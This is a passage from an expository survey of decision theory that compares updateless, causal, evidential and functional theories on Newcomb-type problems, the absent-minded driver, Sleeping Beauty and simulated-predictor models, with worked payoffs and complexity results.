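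That reply doesn't address the timing. The predictor examined the policy the agent had last week, and a follower of CDT will say that today's choice can't cause last week's policy. Barnett accepts that choosing one box now means choosing to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. Whether the agent really chooses this or was just lucky to be that kind of agent is much the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem itself.

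### Choosing a policy while still updating

An agent that ranks whole policies instead of acts will still take both boxes if it first updates on seeing that the box is full. Given that the box is full, every policy that takes both boxes in that situation has an expected payoff of $1,001,000, while every policy that takes only the full box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act only if it selects its decision rule and stops conditioning on its observation. They sort decision theories by whether the theory updates and which kind of dependence it counts. The table gives the results for six theories. The last column covers a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

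| Theory | Closed-box Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the three theories that update take both boxes and the three that don't update take only one, regardless of the kind of dependence involved. With a closed box, the agent has no observation to update on, but choosing a policy rather than an act still changes what CDT recommends, because only intervening on the policy affects the forecast. This effect disappears if the agent sees the contents and updates on them. FDT's special notion of dependence matters only in the last column, where the twins' policies have no causal influence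 on each other.

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT may be an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only statistics about how agents with different decision rules fare, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems whose validity is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because paying has the lower value when judged before any letter arrives.

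Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, had reached a similar result by another route. They extended both theories to agents that act and observe many times, and found two ways to extend EDT. An agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state of the world. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about the past, so intervening on the whole policy gives the same result as intervening on the next action.

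The two versions of EDT can disagree. In one example, a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence notes that it wouldn't pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that uses only its next action as evidence doesn't have this information yet, so it goes to the doctor.

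Both versions of the agent, however, make the same choice in a variant of Newcomb's problem that lets the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. They avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they had looked. Even the version that uses its whole policy as evidence conditions on everything it has seen so far and accepts only plans it would still carry out when the time came, so it never plans to look and then take one box.

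### The case from precommitment and success

Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, since it could always ignore what it learned. But a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this avoidance of free information against EDT. An updateless agent wouldn't pay for one, because seeing the money doesn't change what it does.

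A second argument starts from a binding contract, described by Everitt and colleagues, that costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 for taking both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. The fine makes the agent prefer one box, so against a 99% accurate predictor it expects $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000 instead of $11,000. An agent that acts as though it had signed keeps the $300,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as though one had committed to it.

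Barnett sympathises with this principle but shows that it doesn't hold in general. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer. Anyone who registered an interest last year gets $100 off, but the buyer can't remember whether she did. If the chance that she registered is *p*, signing up is worth 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so she should sign up only if *p* is at least one half. Registering and then signing up was the best plan, but if she didn't register, signing up now won't get her the discount. In transparent Newcomb, the principle is plausible because the predictor rewards the policy itself, whether or not the agent ever committed to it. Barnett argues that policy-based CDT can treat the two cases differently.

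The broadest argument is from success. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Meacham holds that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, that is a reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer the first. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, turns these ideas into a method, arguing that decision theorists should compare theories by their results, as a pharmacist tests drugs, instead of deducing the right theory from axioms.

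Greene's comparison also shows where the two sides disagree. In one imaginary trial, the treatment is the act, and the forecast is held fixed. People who take both boxes then get $1,000 more than people who take one, whether the boxes are closed or transparent. In a second trial, the treatment is the decision theory a person follows, and the predictor can respond to it. People whose theory tells them to take one box then tend to get a million dollars, while the others tend to get a thousand. Both trials measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a person who cares only about causes can still favour one box. But the trials can't show whether the agent standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act or a decision theory. Assigning people a theory before the forecast gives them an opportunity to influence it that she no longer has.

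### Rational acts and profitable dispositions

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) grants that people who take one box usually end up with a million dollars and people who take both usually don't. Schwarz still considers taking both boxes rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. Schwarz thinks the real disagreement is about whether to judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agents who show it do. David Lewis gave a similar answer for the closed-box version in 1981, arguing that the predictor reserved the million for people it expected to be irrational. With transparent boxes, the agent can see that nothing she does will remove the money.

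Many two-boxers concede that the disposition to take one box is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory that implies its followers should stop using it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. MacAskill compares such a theory with utilitarianism, which may well imply that people should not calculate utilities all day. In what MacAskill calls Global CDT, one judges acts, characters and rules each by their own effects. Taking both boxes can then be the best act even if the best sort of person to be is one who takes only one.

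MacAskill's main objection is that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest one. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it is taken. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. If she had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb.

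Judged beforehand, that is an excellent policy. Always taking Right costs $100. Always taking Left is free but carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, so it is better unless that death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski defends the policy on these grounds in a reply below MacAskill's post, treating the process that puts agents into a decision problem as part of the problem. This is consistent, but it requires a great sacrifice from the one agent in a trillion trillion who sees the bomb and must still take Left.

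Some defenders of indirect reasoning would not go that far. Gauthier's view, as the philosopher MacIntosh sets it out, rules out carrying through an intention when a person can expect to end up worse off than she would have been without it. The hitchhiker who pays passes this test, since without the intention she would probably be dead. So does the agent who leaves $1,000 behind and keeps the million. Someone who pays Omega after tails fails, because she would be $100 better off if she had never been disposed to pay, and the agent who takes the bomb fails by much more. Under this test, an agent may honour a policy that has benefited her but not one that could have benefited her only if events had gone differently, a distinction that updateless choice does not make.

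A post from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, tries to keep the recommendations without calling the recommended acts best in the ordinary sense. It treats them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. On this view, a follower of CDT can agree that paying Omega gains nothing now and still ask whether she should honor a plan she would have made.

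### The choice of prior

An updateless agent also has to decide which probabilities to keep using. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 LessWrong post, raises the question of where the two probabilities of one half in the $4,950 calculation come from. They describe a coin that has not yet landed, but the agent hears about the coin only after it has landed. A follower of CDT or EDT needs only her present beliefs, while an updateless agent also needs an earlier set and must justify acting on them after she has learned more.

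MacAskill supports this point with the example of a person whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches, but who has since tasted both avocado and hummus and prefers hummus. If she judges by her prior, it seems she should order avocado. Demski answers that this confuses a policy with an act. The policy "order whichever you turn out to like" has a higher value under the prior than "order avocado", so an updateless agent orders hummus. This answer is right, for the same reason that Dai's agent learns from the urn, but it doesn't specify which prior to use when that choice changes the result.

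In counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on which other beings the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Once Omega has appeared, an agent that updates can ignore No-mega. An updateless agent still has to consider every being that might have rewarded or punished its response to Omega, because that response affects what it would have received from them.

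A thought experiment can simply stipulate the agent's prior. In real life, people have no earliest set of beliefs to return to, and it isn't clear how much such a set should contain. For example, if Omega had used the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, an agent could gain from having treated that digit as a matter of chance, so someone would have to decide how much arithmetic the agent's prior already includes.

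In one variant of the mugging, always paying beats always refusing under any prior for the coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 after either result, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The complaint about paying for a prize that only somebody else could win therefore no longer applies. A follower of CDT still refuses, because whatever she would have done after the other result, keeping the $100 leaves her $100 richer.

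## Can the predictor be redrawn as a copy of the agent?

An updateless agent reaches the ex ante optimal policy by acting as though it had not learned what it has observed. Another proposal keeps updating and CDT but changes what the agent believes about its position. A predictor might work out an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. An agent that finds itself choosing might then be that copy, in which case its choice causes the forecast. The proposal builds on a problem game theorists found in games with no predictor, where an agent's evidence depends on its policy because the agent forgets.

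### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, and he must take the second exit from the motorway to do so. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*, meaning that a single path through the game tree visits the same information set more than once.

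A driver who doesn't randomise can never get home, because he does the same thing at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so his policy is worth

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best choice is *p* = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

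When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is. He reaches the first exit on every trip but the second on only a fraction *p* of trips, so over many trips, 1/(1 + *p*) of the exits he reaches are first exits. Under the best policy, that is 3/5. What he can infer from being at an exit therefore depends on his policy, even though nobody is predicting him.

Suppose he now asks what probability *r* of continuing would be best from here on. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4*r* − 3*r*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *r*) + *r* = 4 − 3*r*. His expected payoff is therefore

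3/5 × (4*r* − 3*r*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*r*).

This is highest at *r* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he sticks to his plan. So he wants to change the plan, even though he still wants the same things and already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical.

A driver who changed his plan would then have different beliefs and would want to change the plan again.

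| Probability of continuing | Chance that the exit is the first | Best revised probability | Value of the policy, judged in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Only a driver who continues with probability 4/9 has no wish to revise his policy. His policy and beliefs are consistent with each other, but he does worse on average than a driver who follows the original plan.

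### Does the driver control one exit or both?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that this creates a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit decides only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he can't control his action there from where he is, so he should treat it as fixed.

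Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving the motorway now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will go home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

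Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that this happens with every ex ante optimal policy, and the driver's case shows why. For any *p*, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3*p* at the first exit and loses 3 at the second. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so the weighted total is (4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* = 4 − 6*p*. This is also the slope of V(*p*), because a small change in his policy affects the payoff through each exit, and he weights the two effects in the same proportions when he uses his beliefs about which exit he is at. At the best policy the slope is zero, so he is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

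In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics that this assumption is plausible, but that they see no reason to treat it as the only correct one. Their critics had said that a driver would need a mysterious psychic process to control his choice at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also criticise Gilboa's suggestion to treat the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. That game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2 that no single driver can achieve.

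Their best example is a driver who really can control both exits. A program chooses his action at each exit, then offers to replace itself with another program that, from then on, continues past each exit with a stated probability. If that probability is 1/3, a driver who has followed the best plan so far expects a payoff of 1.8 if he accepts and 1.6 if he refuses.

But this calculation relies on a doubtful belief. The driver thinks he may be at the second exit because he assumes he refused the offer at the first. If the argument for accepting convinces him now, it would have convinced him there too, and he would not be receiving the offer a second time. He must then be at the first exit, where accepting is worth 1 and refusing is worth 4/3. Halpern made a similar assumption in the same debate, that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein answer, correctly,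 that a driver who reconsiders and keeps his plan can't infer that he is at the first exit, but that driver isn't changing anything.

### Counting exits or counting trips

The reply by Aumann and his co-authors also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting exits. He could instead divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both exits, so the chance of being at the first exit becomes 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3. He would rather continue for certain, so the best plan is no longer stable.

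Philosophers have the same disagreement about the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. *Thirders* count awakenings and say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3. *Halfers* say the probability remains 1/2, because she already knew she would wake either way.

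Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which method is right, but they show that a halfer can lose money predictably. In Beauty's terms, suppose that at each awakening somebody offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A halfer always accepts. She gains $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, so she loses $0.45 on average.

Oddly, counting exits makes the driver value his trip at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, though he valued it at 4/3 in the bar and always knew he would reach one. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) separates this effect from choice by using a passenger who has nothing to decide. The car leaves the motorway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before setting off, the passenger thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the car will turn off at the first exit. When she notices that the car is at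 an exit, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is the first, and so only a 1/3 chance that the car turns off at the first exit. Her probabilities have changed without any news, because longer trips contain more moments at which she might be asking where she is.

### Drawing the forecast as another decision

A strategy-dependent node in a game tree is rather like the driver's other exit. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil argues that one can replace it with a player decision in the same information set as the real one. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the new tree has two steps.

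1. The agent chooses inside the predictor's calculation. If it takes one box, the million goes into the opaque box.
2. The agent chooses again, in front of the real boxes, and receives what it takes.

The tree now contains only ordinary chance moves and decisions, but the agent, like the absent-minded driver, can't tell which step it is at. If it takes one box with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so it should always take one box.

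AlephNeil also notices that the driver's tree matches a version of Parfit's hitchhiker. The first exit corresponds to the rescuer's judgement of the traveller, the second exit corresponds to the traveller's arrival in the city, and continuing corresponds to paying. Death in the desert is worth 0, a free ride 4 and a paid ride 1. The best policy is then to pay two times in three, because the fare takes up most of the value of the ride. With the earlier payoffs, where death is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, the best policy is to pay every time.

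Redrawing the predictor as a copy gives a follower of CDT a new reason to take one box even when the boxes are transparent. The predictor can run a copy that seems to see a full box, so an agent that sees a million dollars may be the copy. Suppose the agent would take one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise. The copy and the real agent then each see a full box once, so the agent assigns a probability of one half to being the copy. Taking one box brings the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 if the agent is the copy, and loses $1,000 if it is the real agent. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,000. The agent has updated on what it sees, but it must doubt that what it sees is real, as Demski's stricter form of calibration also required.

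Counterfactual mugging becomes even simpler when redrawn this way. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy that hears "tails". If it lands tails, the real agent hears "tails". The two decisions lie on different branches, so the agent never passes through its information set twice, and the tree has perfect recall. Because both hear "tails", hearing it is no longer evidence about the coin. A follower of CDT therefore gives each branch a probability of one half. Paying is worth as much to her as it was before the toss, so she pays.

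The letter in XOR blackmail also becomes evidence of something different. The predictor runs a copy of every homeowner to see how she would respond to the letter. A homeowner who would refuse to pay gets a real letter only if she has termites, which is 1% of the time. So about 99% of the times she seems to be reading the letter are inside the predictor's calculation, and for her the letter implies a 2% chance of termites instead of certainty. She still refuses, because paying would waste $1,000 if the letter is real and save nothing if it isn't.

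### What the redrawing assumes

AlephNeil bases the redrawing on the philosophical claim that a person and a functionally identical automaton do not differ in principle. This claim is easier to accept for software. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions an AI agent that another agent simulates to check that it will be trustworthy when deployed. The deployed agent has no access to what the simulated one saw, so the two can share an information set.

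The agent must also be unable to tell which copy it is. Otherwise it would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and collect $1,001,000. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gain from perfect recall has no upper limit in general. With perfect recall, the absent-minded driver would get 4 instead of 4/3. In Newcomb's problem the gain would be only $1,000, but the predictor would no longer predict the agent's choice, because its copy would behave differently from the agent.

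Some predictors never run a copy of the agent. Suppose a simple predictor reasons about the agent in general terms, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and learn the forecast before choosing. The predictor could not have simulated an agent more powerful than itself, so the game tree has no natural place for a second decision. The agent then needs a theory of what to believe about calculations that nobody has yet carried out, and game trees don't provide one. They also don't settle how to treat the digit of π that could replace the coin in counterfactual mugging.

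Someone who picks the best policy in the redrawn tree doesn't need to know how likely she is to be a copy, but a follower of CDT does, because she evaluates one choice at a time and the effects of that choice depend on whether she is a copy.

### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this second approach can go. They start from a suggestion by Scott Aaronson and several others that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem should wonder whether it is a simulation. If the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

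The simulation has to be modified slightly if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 75% if the agent takes one box and 25% if it takes both. Always taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and always taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box with probability 50%. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. This predictor is right 75% of the time, as required.

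This is Sleeping Beauty again, because the agent decides once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder gives each of the three decisions the same probability, so it has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and taking one box is better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667. A halfer gives the simulation a probability of 1/4, but also takes one box.

Thirders and halfers can choose differently when the predictor is much weaker. If the predictor's accuracy is *R*, it has to run a simulation with probability 2*R* − 1. A thirder takes one box whenever *R* is above 0.5005, which is exactly when one-boxing is the better policy. A halfer switches to one box only at about 0.501, so it chooses the worse policy between those two values. The range is tiny because the million is so large, but the result is general. Cooper and colleagues build on *generalised thirding*, where the probability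 of being at a given decision is proportional to the number of times one expects to face it. The driver used this rule to arrive at 3/5, and Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that the best plan is stable relies on it.

### A twin who runs three simulations

Other agents can depend on one's policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Dorothea, who has robbed a bank with her identical twin, Theodora. Each must either cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

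| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Theodora is the hesitant twin mentioned earlier. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

A simple process produces this seemingly arbitrary function. At each awakening, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two awakenings, this makes six simulated Dorotheas in addition to the real one. By generalised thirding, Dorothea has a probability of 1/7 of being the real Dorothea and 6/7 of being one of Theodora's simulations.

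If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then changes the chance that Theodora cooperates at that awakening by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability *F*(*p*), and it is then worth 3. Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

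6/7 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2.

A CDT agent can settle on a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that this expression gives her no reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues find three ratifiable policies. The payoffs below follow from the ex ante value, 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

| Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Why she doesn't depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | The other simulations always agree, so her choice never affects the majority |
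| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Both actions are equally good |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Both actions are equally good |

The last policy is ex ante optimal, so CDT permits it, but CDT also permits the second policy, which is the worst of all. Dorothea's beliefs about where she is depend on how the simulations work, and her estimate of what her choice achieves depends on the policy she expects to follow. If she expects always to defect, she correctly concludes that no single act of cooperation would help, even though a different policy would. Selecting the best policy still requires comparing the three by their ex ante values, and that comparison is enough to find the best policy without CDT.

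### When no exact simulation exists

Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can exactly reproduce a dependence function, such as Theodora's *F*, if and only if the function can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients.

With two actions, the condition is easy to check, because a non-constant polynomial qualifies as long as it equals 0 or 1 only when *p* is 0 or 1. The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails this test. It equals 0 at *p* = 0, so the dependant must defect whenever every simulation defects. But it equals 1 at *p* = 1/2, so the dependant must cooperate for certain there, even though every simulation might still defect.

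In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time. She therefore cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1, and Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). This square root is not a polynomial in *p*, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it.

If a dependence function is at least continuous, Theodora can approximate it by running many simulations and applying the function to the share that cooperate. As the number of simulations grows, her behaviour approaches what the function requires, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the original. Some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the approximate problems therefore approaches an optimal policy of the original. This guarantee is fairly weak because, as Cooper and colleagues show, adding ever smaller wiggles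 to the approximations can make a sequence of permitted policies approach almost any policy.

A stronger result holds if the function is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. A follower of CDT considers only what happens if she changes one action while keeping the rest of her policy fixed. For that purpose it is enough to describe how each dependant responds to small changes near the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues call the resulting theory *generalised generalised thirding*. It gives each dependant *j* a weight ρ*ⱼ*, which must be large enough to account for how strongly *j* responds to such changes. The probability of being at a decision *s* that belongs to *j* is then

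P(*s*) = ρ*ⱼ* × (expected number of times *s* occurs) / (the same product summed over all decisions).

The theory also specifies how each action the agent takes "as" a dependant changes that dependant's behaviour. In the medicated version, one suitable choice of weights gives Dorothea a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora at one of her awakenings. If she is herself, cooperating loses her 2. If she is Theodora, it raises by 0.2 the chance that Theodora cooperates both times, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever policy she expects to follow. CDT therefore permits only the policy of always cooperating, which is also the best policy.

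The main theorem covers every problem in their framework with differentiable dependence functions. CDT combined with these beliefs permits a policy if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise its ex ante value. CDT therefore always permits an ex ante optimal policy, since no shift of any size raises its value. It also permits policies that are only better than their near neighbours, and some, like Dorothea's 0.36, where the value is momentarily flat. The basic framework has a single observation, but Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to several by applying it to each in turn while holding the responses to the others fixed.

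### What kind of belief is this?

The probabilities in these examples are partly arbitrary. In the first version of the twin story, Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignore it. This would not change her behaviour, but it would lower Dorothea's probability of being herself from 1/7 to 1/9. In the second version, another permissible choice of weights gives 1/3 instead of 1/6. CDT permits the same set of policies in every case, so the differences don't matter in practice. But it is hard to regard 1/7 as Dorothea's opinion about where she is if 1/9 would work equally well and nothing in Theodora's behaviour favours either.

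Cooper and colleagues offer a reason to take such beliefs seriously even when nobody runs a simulation. They suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. An agent that is sure a forecast will match its choice could then treat the forecast as a copy of itself.

The framework doesn't specify why the dependant responds to the agent's policy. It treats a predictor that read the agent's DNA at birth the same as one that runs its program, although Cooper and colleagues note that a causal planner who was already alive would see no benefit in committing to one box. Their ex ante value is evidential, meaning it measures how well the agent expects to do given that it has a certain policy. If someone listed the gene in the smoking lesion problem as a dependant, the smoker would assign some probability to being her own gene, and CDT could recommend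 that she abstain.

### Sudden jumps and shared coins

The approach fails when the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it, then gives the agent the bottle the next day. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

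But an agent that expects to follow this policy expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, it would rather drink. If it is the demon's simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink in any case. Any probability of being the real agent therefore gives drinking the higher expected utility under CDT, so CDT doesn't permit the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can avoid this if it meets two modest conditions. The first is that it gives some probability to being an exact copy of oneself whenever such a copy might exist, and holds that one's action there makes a difference. The second is that it gives no probability to situations that can't arise under the policy. The demon would have to read the policy itself, which is possible if the agent is a computer program. Watching simulations wouldn't be enough, because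 the demon could never distinguish an agent that won't drink from one that drinks once in a billion times.

The simulation and the real agent also have to randomise independently. In another example, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in the box that its simulation did not choose. If the simulation chose neither, the predictor picked a box at random. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, they choose different boxes half the time, and the agent gains $0.50 on average. This is the best policy, and CDT permits it. If they must share a coin, they always choose the same box and the agent always loses its dollar, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But whatever the agent believes about the simulation, one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, so a CDT agent that might be the real one always wants to buy. The same problem arises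 with the predictors in earlier examples that can foresee the agent's coin toss.

### How hard is it to find the best policy?

A single player with perfect recall can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. Redrawing a predictor as a copy usually gives up perfect recall, which makes the best policy harder to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that the expected payoff in any single-player game is a polynomial in the player's action probabilities, as it was for the driver, and that any polynomial can be turned into such a game. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no polynomial-time method exists for it unless one also exists for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. It remains NP-hard even for games with a single information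 set and at most three moves in a row.

The policies that CDT permits under generalised thirding are easier to find than the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the polynomial, the points where no small allowed change improves the value to a first approximation. An agent can search for one by repeatedly adjusting its policy in a direction that increases the value. No known fast method always finds one to high precision, but the problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is easier than the NP-hard problems. The gap between permitting the best policy and selecting it is therefore also computational, because ruling out a better policy elsewhere is harder than checking whether small changes help.

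Recent work has made some games with forgetful players easier to solve. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) reorders a player's actions to turn some difficult games into equivalent ones that can be solved in polynomial time. The method assumes that players are never absent-minded. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) also rules out absent-mindedness, since it considers only games in which players know how many moves they have made.

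That leaves out most redrawn predictors, because the copy's choice and the real agent's choice usually lie on the same path. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains why counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard family of methods for solving poker, doesn't carry over to games where this happens. Those methods rely on the idea of a player acting so as to reach an information set. If the player can reach the same set several times, it is unclear which visit this means, or even what counts as the past.

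Redrawing a predictor as a copy removes an unfamiliar kind of node from the tree, but in a game with other players it can also mean that a solution is no longer guaranteed to exist. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium when players have imperfect recall and randomise afresh at each move.

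## Where does an agent end up if it learns from evidence its own policy produced?

Up to now the agent has known how the predictor works, so it could calculate what evidence each policy would produce. Many agents have to learn this from a record that covers only the policies somebody has followed. An agent can then settle on a policy that looks best in the record, even though one it has never tried would do better.

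### A bet that confirms itself

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, describe a gambler who repeatedly bets on the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, but the gambler knows only that there are 90 in total. She wins €1 if she names the right colour. If she loses, she learns only that the ball was one of the other two colours.

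Suppose she keeps betting on green. She wins about 39% of the time, which is better than the one time in three she would expect if the colours were equally common. Eventually she knows almost exactly how many balls are green, but she learns nothing about how the other 55 divide between black and yellow. If she assumes an even split, she expects black to win about 31% of the time, so she stays with green. Black would actually win half the time, so she gives up 11 cents per bet on average, and she never sees a result that gives her a reason to change.

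Battigalli and colleagues call a policy *self-confirming* if it is the best policy according to the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the agent observes in the long run while following it. The agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take can still be wrong. The idea comes from game theory, where Battigalli proposed a version in 1987 and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave it its present name in 1993.

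Trying black now and then would help, but it may not be enough. The gambler will lose her first three bets on black one time in eight, which could lead her to stop betting on it for good. Even a patient agent, who experiments early on for the sake of later winnings, may stop before she has found the truth, because further experiments look less and less worthwhile as her beliefs settle.

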